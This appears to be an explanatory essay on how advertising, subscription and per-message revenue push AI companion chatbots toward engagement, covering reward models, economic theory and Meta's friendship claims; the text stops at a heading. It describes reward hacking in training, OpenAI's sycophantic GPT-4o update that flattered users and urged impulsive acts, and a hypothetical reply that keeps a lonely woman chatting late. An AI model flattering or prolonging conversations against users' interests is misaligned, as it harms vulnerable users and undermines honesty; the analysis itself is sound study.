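# How advertising and engagement revenue shape the behaviour of AI companion chatbots

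## What is a companion chatbot, and what decides how it behaves?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI program that a company builds for a continuing personal relationship with the user, rather than mainly to complete tasks. Its instructions give it a persona with a name, a personality and a backstory. It keeps some memory of earlier conversations, asks how the user feels, and may send proactive messages, which arrive when the user has not just written. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes the product as a large language model inside three layers: a persona definition, a memory store and a set of cues that make the program seem human. At Character.AI, one of the best-known companies in the field, those cues have included typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a reply. California and New York now define such products in law,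 using tests that also depend on what the software does.

Companion chatbots are usually contrasted with task assistants. OpenAI positions ChatGPT mainly as a tool for information and problem-solving, while Replika's makers market it as an emotional companion, and according to *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of assistants tend to see the exchange as a transaction. But companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying software, and *A Life of Its Own* (2026) attributes the difference to the companion's relational purpose and the settings that serve it. People also use assistants as companions. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of US adults said they used chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions*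 (2026) used a broader measure, counting any social, emotional or personal use of general-purpose models, and found such use among 27% of American adults who use the internet. Of those users, 31% considered the chatbot a friend.

The idea dates from 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that looked for a keyword in a typed sentence and rearranged the user's words into a reply by fixed rules. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing of the world and the speaker will still keep a "sense of being heard and understood" (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). His own secretary, who had watched him write the program, insisted that he leave the room so that she could talk to it alone, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Microsoft brought companionship to a mass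 audience with XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from Siri and Alexa by its main goal, long-term emotional connection, and reports 660 million users, an unaudited figure. Replika followed in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had begun by coding a chatbot to replace a friend who had died, as Rödder (2026) recounts in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, and Replika now claims more than 42 million users. Character.AI, founded by two former Google researchers, opened to the public in 2022 and let users write the characters themselves. One founder, Noam Shazeer, spoke at the time of millions of people who were lonely or needed someone to talk to, according to The Spokesman-Review's *'Chat' with Musk, Trump or Xi*. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook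 and Instagram, added 28 characters to its messaging apps alongside a general assistant. Celebrities played some of them. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) lists Kendall Jenner as Billie, a "no-BS, ride-or-die companion". Replika and Character.AI began as start-ups, whereas Meta is an incumbent platform, meaning an established company that adds companions to services which already have a huge audience and, in its case, an advertising business.

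### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

ELIZA's replies came from rules that Weizenbaum could read and edit. A modern chatbot's behaviour instead develops over several stages, and a company can steer it at each one.

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a strong pretrained model that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. A model that had also gone through the later training stages named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

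The next stage is fine-tuning on examples. The model is still trained to predict text, but the text now consists of well-made conversations, from which it learns to answer questions in a particular way. The choice of examples already gives a companion chatbot a certain tone.

Examples show a model what to imitate, but they are poor at conveying that one acceptable reply is better than another. Developers therefore collect preference data, which records which of two replies a human judge preferred. In an example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other says the panic is normal, suggests a single practice run and then recommends rest. Both give much the same advice, so a judge would be choosing between them mostly on tone.

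Human judges cannot read millions of replies, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a single number. In the common Bradley–Terry method, the predicted chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

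Equal scores give a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the judges' choices.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot model to make high-scoring replies more likely, repeating the process many times. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective". This is a serious weakness because a model trained hard enough to raise its score can learn to write replies that score well without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Engineers call this reward hacking, and they restrain it by limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point.

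A developer can also train a scoring model on user signals instead of people's questionnaire answers. These signals are actions that the company treats as judgements of a reply, such as tapping thumbs up or continuing to chat. Meta has used both kinds of model for its characters.

The remaining stages happen around the model. The persona prompt is text that the software places before the conversation each time the model writes a reply, so one model can play thousands of characters. Developers can use data to choose a persona. For the WeChat version of XiaoIce, Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft labelled millions of users as "desired" or not, based on whether their chats contained swearing, bullying and the like. Most of the desired users were young women, so the team designed the persona of an 18-year-old girl who was "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate". Content rules limit personas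 and conversations. Developers enforce these rules through training, instructions and filters, and sometimes by deleting a character, as happened to an early Hitler chatbot on Character.AI.

Last, the company decides what to release. In an A/B test, it gives randomly chosen users different versions of the product and compares what they do. If it releases only the versions that people use more, it selects for whatever makes them use the product more, even if it used no user signals in training.

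### One message, two scores

Suppose a woman who lives alone opens a companion app at one in the morning. She writes that she can't sleep, that nobody has messaged her all day, and that the app is the only place she talks to anyone.

The software generates two candidate replies. The first says that a day of silence like that would hurt anyone, reminds her that she had meant to ring her sister, suggests doing it tomorrow, and wishes her good night. The second says that the chatbot was hoping she would write and had been thinking about her, and asks what she would have wanted someone to say to her today. Both are warm, though the second is arguably more charming.

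A judge of helpfulness might score the first reply 0.8 out of 1 and the second 0.4. Those scores would fit the design advice in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, which recommends letting conversations end naturally and warns against implying that the AI has needs the user must meet. A predictor of continued chatting instead estimates the chance that she will write again within, say, ten minutes. It might give the first reply 0.35 and the second 0.8, because a reply that sends her to bed makes her less likely to write again soon, even if it is the right reply.

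All four numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. If the developer weights the two scores equally, the first reply gets 0.575 and the second 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the second. If helpfulness carries 60% of the weight, the first wins by 0.62 to 0.56. The replies tie when helpfulness carries about 53%. A small change in the weighting can therefore train the model to keep lonely people up late, even if nobody at the company decided that it should.

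The example is too favourable to the helpfulness judge, who might well prefer the second reply after seeing only one exchange, or might follow instructions to reward charm. It is also too harsh on the predictor, since people often keep talking because a conversation is doing them good. A published exchange with XiaoIce shows how hard it can be to separate helping a user from prolonging the chat. A nervous user said it was time for bed. XiaoIce said to go ahead and added that it would see its idol, a singer, in its dreams. Instead of going to bed, the user asked about the singer, and XiaoIce went on to recommend a song and offer to tell the user about concerts. Zhou and colleagues present the exchange as a display of the system's range, and the user seems to have enjoyed it.

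### The stated target, the trained target and what users meet

The weighting in that example is part of what researchers call an alignment target, meaning the behaviour that a developer's training and rules actually push a model towards. This can differ from the stated target in the company's published principles, marketing and policy documents, even when the company is sincere about it. The behaviour users see can differ from both, because training is imperfect and because personas, stored memories and long conversations put a model in situations that its developers never scored.

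OpenAI documented a case in which a chatbot's behaviour departed from the company's stated target after a change in how it was trained. That target, a public document called the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Before launch, some expert testers had found that the model "felt" slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good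 and no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it within days. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's account is strong evidence about training because the company is describing its own mistake, though it made the assessment quickly and had introduced several changes at once. The account is not evidence about money, because it doesn't connect the new signal to how OpenAI earned its revenue.

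### From revenue to behaviour

Companion chatbots earn money in three main ways. Some carry advertising or supply data to an advertising business; since December 2025, Meta (2025) has used people's conversations with its AI features to help choose the content and ads they see. Others charge a flat subscription, usually alongside a free version; Character.AI's premium tier, for example, costs $9.99 a month. Others sell messages or extras individually. Many products combine these methods, and which users are profitable varies by product.

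If a chatbot's revenue model shapes its behaviour, it must do so indirectly. The revenue model would influence the product metric, which is the number the company uses to judge the product, such as days active, messages sent or renewals. That metric would influence the training signal, which would influence what the chatbot does. Each of these links needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | What it covers | Evidence that bears on it |
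|---|---|---|
| Revenue model | How the product earns money | Company filings, price lists, advertising policies |
| Product metric | What the company counts as success | Internal goals, launch criteria, court exhibits, testimony from staff |
| Training signal | Which judgments and user signals select the replies | Technical papers, developers' accounts of their own training |
| Behaviour | What users actually meet | Controlled experiments, transcripts, comparisons between versions |

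It is harder to show how advertising, engagement metrics and chatbot behaviour are connected than to establish each one separately. XiaoIce's team openly optimised for engagement, meaning how often and how much people use a product, and measured it in conversation turns per session, with an average of 23. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports a single session in China of 7,151 turns, which lasted more than 29 hours, and treats such sessions as a sign of the chatbot's value to users. Zhou and colleagues justify the metric as a measure of emotional connection. They averaged it over one to six months so that short-term tricks would not raise it, since a bland question can prolong one chat but few people return to a bot that asks nothing else. A company can therefore adopt an engagement metric for reasons other than advertising, and the period over which it measures engagement may matter as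 much as the decision to measure it.

A company can sell advertising and train its chatbot for engagement without the first having caused the second. The strongest evidence that revenue drives the training would be a company that changed its revenue model and then its metrics, or internal documents in which staff chose a metric because of the revenue it would bring. Experiments that vary only the training signal can settle the last step, which is whether that signal changes the chatbot's behaviour. Comparisons between companies are easier to find but weaker, because a large advertising company and a subscription start-up also differ in their users, their AI models and their tolerance for scandal.

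## Why would a revenue model change what a chatbot is trained to do?

If the makers of AI companions earn more when people spend more time with their products, they have a reason to make them addictive. Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX centre made this argument in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Whether a company does earn more depends on how it charges, because it pays for the computing behind every reply and can lose money on extra conversation.

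### What one more message is worth

Let *m* be the number of messages a user sends in a month and *c* the computing cost of answering one. An advertising company earns an amount *a* per message from ads in the chat. It may also earn *d* per message by using what the message reveals to choose ads shown elsewhere, as Meta does when it uses AI conversations to select ads in its other apps. Its monthly profit from one user is *m* × (*a* + *d* − *c*), so one more message adds *a* + *d* − *c*. A company that charges *p* per message makes *m* × (*p* − *c*), so one more message adds *p* − *c*.

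With a flat monthly subscription, the company collects the same fee, s, whether the subscriber writes ten messages or a thousand, but each additional message costs it c. Extra messages therefore increase profit only if they make the subscriber more likely to renew. One more message changes expected profit by s times the change in the chance of renewal, minus c.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these incentives can differ. Suppose a new version of the model raises average use from 600 to 700 messages per user a month. Each reply costs $0.001 to compute, ads bring in $0.002 per message, and d is zero. The advertising company makes $0.001 on each of the 100 extra messages, or $0.10 per user a month. A company charging $0.01 per message makes an extra $0.90. A company with a $10 monthly subscription pays an extra $0.10 for computing. Counting only the next month's fee, it profits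 from the change only if the monthly renewal rate rises by more than one percentage point.

| Revenue model | Gain from one more message | 100 extra messages at c = $0.001 | 100 extra messages at c = $0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising (a = $0.002, d = 0) | a + d − c | Gains $0.10 | Loses $0.10 |
| Pay per message (p = $0.01) | p − c | Gains $0.90 | Gains $0.70 |
| Flat fee (s = $10) | s × change in renewal rate − c | Gains only if renewal rises by more than 1 point | Gains only if renewal rises by more than 3 points |

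Charging per message can give a company more reason to encourage chatting than advertising does. At these prices, the pay-per-message company has nine times as much to gain from it, and when computing costs $0.003 a reply, the advertising company would be better off if its users wrote less. Real costs are seldom public, though Character.AI's bankruptcy papers give some evidence of them. If d is $0.002, meaning each message is worth that much more for ads elsewhere, the advertising company again gains $0.10, even at the higher computing cost. An established platform could therefore have reason to encourage conversations that would lose money for a start-up with nowhere else to show ads.

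Suppose the woman who writes to her companion at one in the morning gets a reply that keeps her talking for twenty more messages. At the lower computing cost, those messages are worth two cents to the advertising company and eighteen cents to the company that charges per message. They cost the subscription company two cents, unless the conversation makes her more likely to renew. Two cents is too little to design a product around, but the $0.10 a month per user in the main example comes to $120 million a year across 100 million users.

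The formulas simplify how real businesses work. Revenue per message is an average, and the last message of a long night may carry no ad. If so, the advertising company has less to gain from prolonging the conversation than from bringing the user back the next day. The formulas also understate a subscriber's value by counting only one month's renewal. If nine in ten subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months, and raising the renewal rate by about a tenth of a percentage point covers the cost of the extra computing. A subscription company therefore has good reason to make users attached, if attachment keeps them paying, but little reason to lengthen any particular conversation.

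Many companies also combine revenue models. When OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, free users could avoid them by subscribing or by accepting fewer messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). Free users who wanted to keep their full message allowance therefore had to see ads. By the end of August, OpenAI was reporting advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

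### Measured work and unmeasured work

When a company profits from each message, its owners have a reason to want more messages. That doesn't by itself explain why the people who build the chatbot would pursue messages at the expense of other things the owners want, such as users who are better off. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a paper about how employers should pay workers whose jobs have several parts, gives the classic account of this problem.

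The paper's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity hardly at all. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, whereas critics expected them to shift effort from curiosity to the test. The paper's mathematics supports the critics under fairly general conditions. A worker puts more effort into each task until the reward for a little more only just offsets the added burden. If both tasks draw on the same time and attention, that burden is the same for both, so the worker will do some of each only if the two rewards are equal. The reward for an unmeasured task is zero, so an employer who needs both tasks done must set the other reward to zero too and pay a fixed wage.

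Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They prove that if the job is worthless without some of this unmeasured work, the best contract contains no bonus for finishing on time, even when the builder is willing to bear risk. The proof depends on people enjoying their work enough to do some of it without a bonus, an assumption that economists had usually left out.

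The conclusion is weaker when the two tasks help each other. If drilling basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, rewarding test scores produces more of both. Much of the argument over companion chatbots similarly depends on whether the traits that raise engagement also make a chatbot better company. A better memory or a sense of humour may do both, in which case rewarding engagement will improve the chatbot. Pleading with people who want to leave can raise engagement, but it doesn't make the chatbot better company.

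Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a case that machine-learning engineers would call reward hacking. In 1989, a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a ninth-grade teacher giving her geography students answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating.

In a chatbot company, the theory applies most directly to staff. A product team judged on how many days users are active will work on whatever raises that number. The revenue model influences which number managers choose as a target. An advertising company can count messages and ad sales every day. A subscription company depends on renewals, but each subscriber decides only once a month, which is slow feedback for a team that tests a new model every week. The team may use daily activity as an early sign of renewal, and so end up training the chatbot for engagement even though the company sells no ads.

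The theory applies to the chatbot itself only by analogy, since a language model has no working day to divide and takes no pleasure in its job. But the model cannot both say good night and ask a question that keeps the user up, so rewarding it for continued chatting makes it say good night less often. Training a model without a reward for engagement is similar to paying a fixed wage, in that the model keeps roughly the manner it learned from its examples. Engineers who do add such a reward preserve some of that manner by limiting how far training can change the model.

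Two of the paper's remedies also apply to chatbots. Employers who can't measure the work they want often restrict the activities that compete with it, and a company's content rules could similarly forbid its chatbot to plead with people who want to leave. The other remedy is to give the measurable work to one employee and the rest to another. A company can do this by separating a growth team from a safety team, but both teams still have to work through the same chatbot replies.

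### Selling an audience

Advertising also changes who the customer is. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2003) analyses businesses that must attract two groups because each group values the other's presence. Such a business chooses which group to charge as well as how much. Sony, Sega and Nintendo made their money from game developers, through royalties and fees, and treated players as a loss leader, while the makers of PC operating systems charged consumers instead. In Rochet and Tirole's terms, the users of an ad-funded companion are the loss leader and the advertisers are the profit centre.

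This theory is about prices, and it doesn't establish that the side that pays gets a product built to suit it. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted in a 1998 passage quoted by Proserpio and Wilbur in *advertising is an emergent property* that search engines funded by ads would favour advertisers over the people searching. Their company took $72.5 billion in advertising revenue in the last quarter of 2024. But advertisers pay for an audience, and users who dislike the product can leave, so the effect of ad funding on users depends partly on how readily they leave.

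The number of ads on Facebook has little effect on how much time people spend there. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American users install a browser extension. For one group, it hid 82% of ads, and they spent only 6% more time on the site over six weeks. For another group, it replaced targeted ads with ads meant for other people, and their time on the site fell by 13% in the longer run. People therefore seem to mind irrelevant ads more than numerous ones. The researchers then simulated a Facebook that charged a subscription. In the simulation, advertising earned about as much profit as subscriptions and left users better off, mainly because people are far more sensitive to a price in money than to ads.

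This is good evidence against treating ad funding as exploitation in itself. But the simulation holds the quality of the content constant, and the worry about companions is that the revenue model will change the content. The experiment also concerned a feed of posts, and people may be less tolerant of advertising in a chatbot they confide in. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said that ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. Such reluctance would hurt a companion service in two ways, because what people confide both sustains the relationship and supplies data.

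Ads look worse in theory when some users misread them. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which some people think digital ads are more informative than they are and buy too much. Their demand raises the price for everyone, so even users who judge the ads correctly are worse off than under a subscription. Competition between platforms doesn't fix this in the model, because digital ads weaken that competition. The modelled harm comes entirely from the advertising, so it would occur even if the companion's conversation were harmless.

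Ji and colleagues model a single language model provider that sets the quality, ad load and price of each of its plans. In their model, ads reduce the value users get from a good answer, but a good answer also makes the ads beside it more valuable. When the provider offers both ad-supported and ad-free plans, advertising can fund useful service for people who would otherwise get none. However, the middle plans get worse, and the provider can charge premium subscribers more for the same service because their alternatives are poorer. A moderate cap on ads can serve users better than a ban or no limit.

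"Quality" in this model means capability: a stronger language model, more computation per answer, a larger allowance of messages. The model has no separate term for how a companion treats its users, so it can't describe a chatbot that is highly capable and also discourages people from leaving. *Informational Bundling, Freemium, and Content Menu Design* (Abreu, Ichihashi and colleagues, 2023) comes a little closer to covering behaviour, because it lets a platform choose which content each user sees. It shows that an ad-funded monopolist will keep some high-quality content from the users who value quality least, which a subscription monopolist never finds worthwhile.

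### When engagement is the goal

Other papers model a platform that simply maximises attention. Of these, *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) reaches the bleakest result, without assuming that users are foolish or addicted. In its model, a person must choose between two actions and doesn't know which is right. A correct choice is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and each unit of time spent waiting for information subtracts 2. Guessing immediately is worth zero on average. The person can take in only so much information at a time, so it can arrive quickly or be reliable, but not both.

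A user who could choose would want a tip that is right about 73% of the time and takes about 0.11 units of time to arrive on average, for a net benefit of 0.24. A platform that earns money from attention can instead offer a tip that is right 92% of the time but takes 0.40 units to arrive, which reduces the net benefit to 0.02. That is still better than guessing, so a rational user waits, and the platform holds the user's attention more than three and a half times as long. The platform can keep making tips more accurate and slower until the net benefit is zero. Hébert and Zhong prove that the platform's best strategy always leaves users no better off than if they had never used it. Under this strategy, the platform shows users a stream of mostly irrelevant material with an occasional item that settles the question.

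The proof requires a platform that knows exactly what the user wants and can shape information freely. If the platform can change the user's beliefs only in small steps, then under certain conditions the interests of the two sides coincide and the user keeps the whole benefit. The result is also difficult to apply to companions, because the user in the model wants an answer and on balance loses from the time spent getting it, whereas many people open a companion app for the conversation. The result fits best where someone brings the chatbot a question, such as whether to ring an estranged brother, and the company profits from leaving it unresolved. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) studies a similar conflict between an adviser who gains from delay and a client who is harmed by it. It finds that when the two start from different beliefs, the adviser often does best by first revealing the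 possibility the client already leans towards.

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, compare revenue models directly. They define an addictive service as one that is less worth joining but harder to stop using. In one of their examples, a user who spends an amount of attention x on a service with addictiveness k gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(x − k). At one unit of attention, raising k from 0 to 0.5 cuts the user's benefit from 0.63 to 0.39 but raises the marginal benefit of attention from 0.37 to 0.61, so the user is worse off yet has more reason to continue.

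A platform that earns its revenue from attention will accept a worse service in exchange for a more addictive one, as long as people still join. A platform that charges a price unrelated to use sets addictiveness to zero, since compulsive use earns it nothing and it would have to charge less for a worse service. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that a flat fee makes a product less addictive. Users can still be better off with free platforms, though. In the same example, suppose a user has two units of attention to divide between two platforms and no other use for them. The user's net benefit is 0.77 when both platforms are free and somewhat addictive, but 0.47 when both charge and neither is addictive, because the fees exceed what the user gains from the better service.

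The flat-fee result also may not hold for companion apps. Ichihashi and Kim assume that people foresee how a service will affect them and pay once to join it. Someone who downloads a companion app out of curiosity may not foresee its effects. Real subscriptions also come up for renewal every month, so a company that charges a flat fee can still make money from a habit that is hard to break.

A platform may train for engagement even without a revenue motive. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) suppose that a platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. Each user in the model has an impulsive side, which continues whenever the last item was tempting,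 and a reflective side, which knows when it has had enough and decides whether to come back.

In a simple example, a user's reflective side wants ten items on average and gains a net 1 from each, while every item after that wastes time worth 1. If half of all items are tempting, impulse adds one unwanted item on average, so the user consumes 11 items for a net benefit of 9. If the tempting share rises to 90%, the user consumes 19 items for a net benefit of 1. The platform sees engagement rise by more than two thirds and concludes that people love the change. At 95%, the expected benefit is negative and the reflective user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

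A subscription company or a charity could also mistake engagement for what users value on reflection, which weakens any simple inference that advertising is why a chatbot is trained for engagement. The revenue model would still affect how soon the company discovered the mistake. When users must decide each month whether a service is worth $10, the company gets regular evidence of their considered judgment, although some subscriptions renew because users forget to cancel. An ad-funded company has less reason to look for the mistake until users leave.

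Users can try to correct the platform themselves, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows that this places a burden on them. In its example, a person wants calm music for work but listens longer to something else, and can change the recommendations only by engaging less with what the algorithm offers. Similarly, users of a companion chatbot would have to break off conversations they are enjoying so that the software learns to end them sooner.

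### What weakens the push

Getting users to send more messages can lower a company's total earnings if it drives some of them away. In the opening example, where a reply costs $0.001, the advertising company earns $0.60 a month from a user before the change and $0.70 after it. If nine in ten users stay each month before the change, it raises total earnings per user only when monthly retention falls by less than about 1.7 percentage points. The limit is the same for the company that charges per message, since both earn in proportion to use. A company that looks only at this quarter's revenue will accept a larger drop in retention than this.

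Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model this choice in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* for chatbots that can attach an ad to any answer. In their model, the provider should show an ad only when it brings in more immediate revenue than an ad-free answer would add through loyalty and later subscriptions. In a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods, a provider that always showed ads earned more at first, then lost users and gained subscribers slowly. Switching to ad-free answers later did not make up the difference. These results depend on assumptions about how much ads annoy people, and the Facebook experiment suggests that the annoyance can be slight. In any case, the need to retain users over the long run discourages only behaviour that they come to resent. A user who has become dependent on a companion scores highly even on an engagement measure averaged over months, like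 XiaoIce's.

Computing cost is the most direct limit on a company's incentive to encourage extra chatting, but that limit is weakening. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen sharply. In the worked example, a fall from $0.003 to $0.001 a reply is enough to turn extra chatting from a loss into a profit for the ad-funded company. Ji and colleagues find that cheaper computing may lead a provider to show fewer ads per user and improve the service, while total advertising revenue rises because each remaining ad is worth more.

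Competition can lead providers to treat users better or worse. Zhang and colleagues find that strong rivals push a provider towards ad-free answers, since users annoyed by ads can switch. According to Ichihashi and Kim, the effect of competition depends on whether people have spare attention. If they do, a rival gives them an alternative and forces each platform to behave better. If their time is already full, a platform can grow only by taking hours from another, and two competing platforms will both be more addictive than a monopolist would be. Either case could apply to companion chatbots, whose makers compete for users' lonely evenings.

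Users may also dislike what a company expects them to want. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that commercial incentives and engagement metrics could make sycophancy permanent in these products. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people want sycophancy by having 1,500 participants take a chatbot's advice on investments, charitable giving and other decisions. Those given a deliberately more sycophantic version found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. A comparison of 102 other models from 17 companies showed no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Users' preferences therefore seem to limit sycophancy in chatbots that give advice. I would not assume the same of companions without further evidence, because people may welcome agreement more when they want comfort than when they want investment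 advice.

Reputation matters most to a company with other products. A scandal over a companion could drive advertisers and users away from all of an incumbent platform's services, a loss that might easily exceed ten cents a user, whereas a start-up has only the companion to lose. But concern for reputation does not always make a chatbot candid. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that gains nothing from agreeing with users and only wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. If people check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by slanting some answers towards what the user already believes. If they check all answers at the same rate, it does best by exaggerating in the other direction. Sycophancy in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its maker was chasing engagement.

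Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder is courteous without a bonus for courtesy, and engineers who care about users will likewise protect them to some extent even when no metric measures it. By the same theory, this goodwill is most reliable where the rewards for measured results are weak. If a large bonus depends on daily activity, engineers give up potential pay for every hour they spend on an unmeasured concern. A company can also favour metrics over staff judgement when no bonus is involved, as OpenAI did when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

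## Is there an unmet demand for friends that AI can fill?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended AI companions by arguing that people have fewer friends than they want. In a spring 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that people were already forming relationships with AI therapists and AI friends, and asked how to keep those relationships healthy. Zuckerberg replied that companies should keep asking that question, but that ruling things out in advance "often cuts off value". He said the average American has fewer than three friends and has demand for "meaningfully more", which he put at "something like 15 friends or something".

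He was less certain than the numbers alone suggest. Pixel Envy's blog post *Meta's A.I. Television* quotes his spoken words, which include "I think" twice before the first number. The published transcript omits both. He also raised the common worry that AI will replace in-person connections, answered "probably not", and called physical connections better "when you can have them". He said people already commonly ask Meta AI how to handle a difficult conversation with a girlfriend or a boss. That use helps with a human relationship, whereas the claim about 15 friends is an argument for supplying a different kind of relationship.

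### Where the numbers come from

Zuckerberg named no source for either number. The survey usually cited for the first is Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 July 2023 Final Topline* (2023), in which Pew asked 5,057 American adults, "Not counting your family, how many close friends do you have?"

| Close friends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 or more | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
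| Share of adults | 8% | 7% | 14% | 18% | 13% | 13% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 13% | 1% |

Only 29% of Pew's respondents reported fewer than three close friends. The median was four, and the mean was at least 4.2, counting everyone in the top group as having exactly ten. The question covered only close friends, so Americans presumably have more friends overall. Pixel Envy found a figure closer to Zuckerberg's in a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In Pew's data, "fewer than three" is too low for the average American, though it describes a large minority, and the 8% with no close friends amount to about 20 million people.

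Among people with at least one close friend, Pew found that 72% were completely or very satisfied with the quality of their friendships, while 5% were not too or not at all satisfied. Pew didn't ask how many friends people want, and people can be pleased with their friends and still want more of them. These answers therefore don't refute Zuckerberg, but they don't support a gap of twelve friends either.

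Pixel Envy suggests that the figure of 15 comes from Robin Dunbar, an anthropologist known for estimating how many relationships people can keep up, and adds that the figure is disputed. If so, the number is a limit on how many friends people can manage and is little evidence of how many they want. That fits Zuckerberg's own remark that at some point people are "just too busy" for anyone else.

### From a shortage to a market

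Psychologists define loneliness as a gap between the social connection people want and what they have, so the idea of an unmet want makes sense. Calling this want "demand" also treats friendship as something a company can supply, an AI friend as a unit of that supply, and use of the product as evidence that the company has met the need. Pixel Envy quotes a parody by Paul Fairie in which the average American has 3 eggs but demand for 15, so a businessman offers 12 photographs of eggs.

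Zuckerberg said that "people use stuff that's valuable for them", and that when he thinks someone's habit is bad but that person finds it valuable, the person is usually right. Economists call inferring value from people's choices revealed preference, and there is a good case for it here. Users know more about their own lives than critics do, and the stigma that Zuckerberg mentioned may lead outsiders to underrate what users get from a companion. Someone who is housebound, or awake when everyone else is asleep, may have no one else to talk to. Companion apps are often free, and they don't depend on finding volunteers. Julian De Freitas, who studies them at Harvard Business School, argued in The Wall Street Journal that society is doing badly enough on loneliness to keep an open mind about "any tool that helps at all". He also thought it reasonable to fear that companions would turn people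 into shut-ins.

Patel, who described himself as pretty libertarian about such things, was unsure whether TikTok's users would say they were happy with the time they spend there. He worried about people "getting totally reward-hacked by our technology". Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want. But intelligent people can still regret how they spend their time. The party guest in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model wants each next crisp but also wishes somebody would take the bowl away. People can also return out of habit, because stopping has become unpleasant. Or each conversation with a chatbot may be worth having but replace time with another person that would have done more good, in which case the other person loses something too.

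People's choices also depend on what a company shows them. During its antitrust trial in 2025, Meta showed that the share of time its users spent on friends' posts had fallen over two years from 22% to 17% on Facebook, and from 11% to 7% on Instagram. Pixel Envy attributes much of the decline to Meta's choice of what to show first, though users may have lost interest in their friends' posts. Because Meta earns advertising revenue from the time people spend on its platforms, it has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that users lost interest.

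### Relief after a conversation

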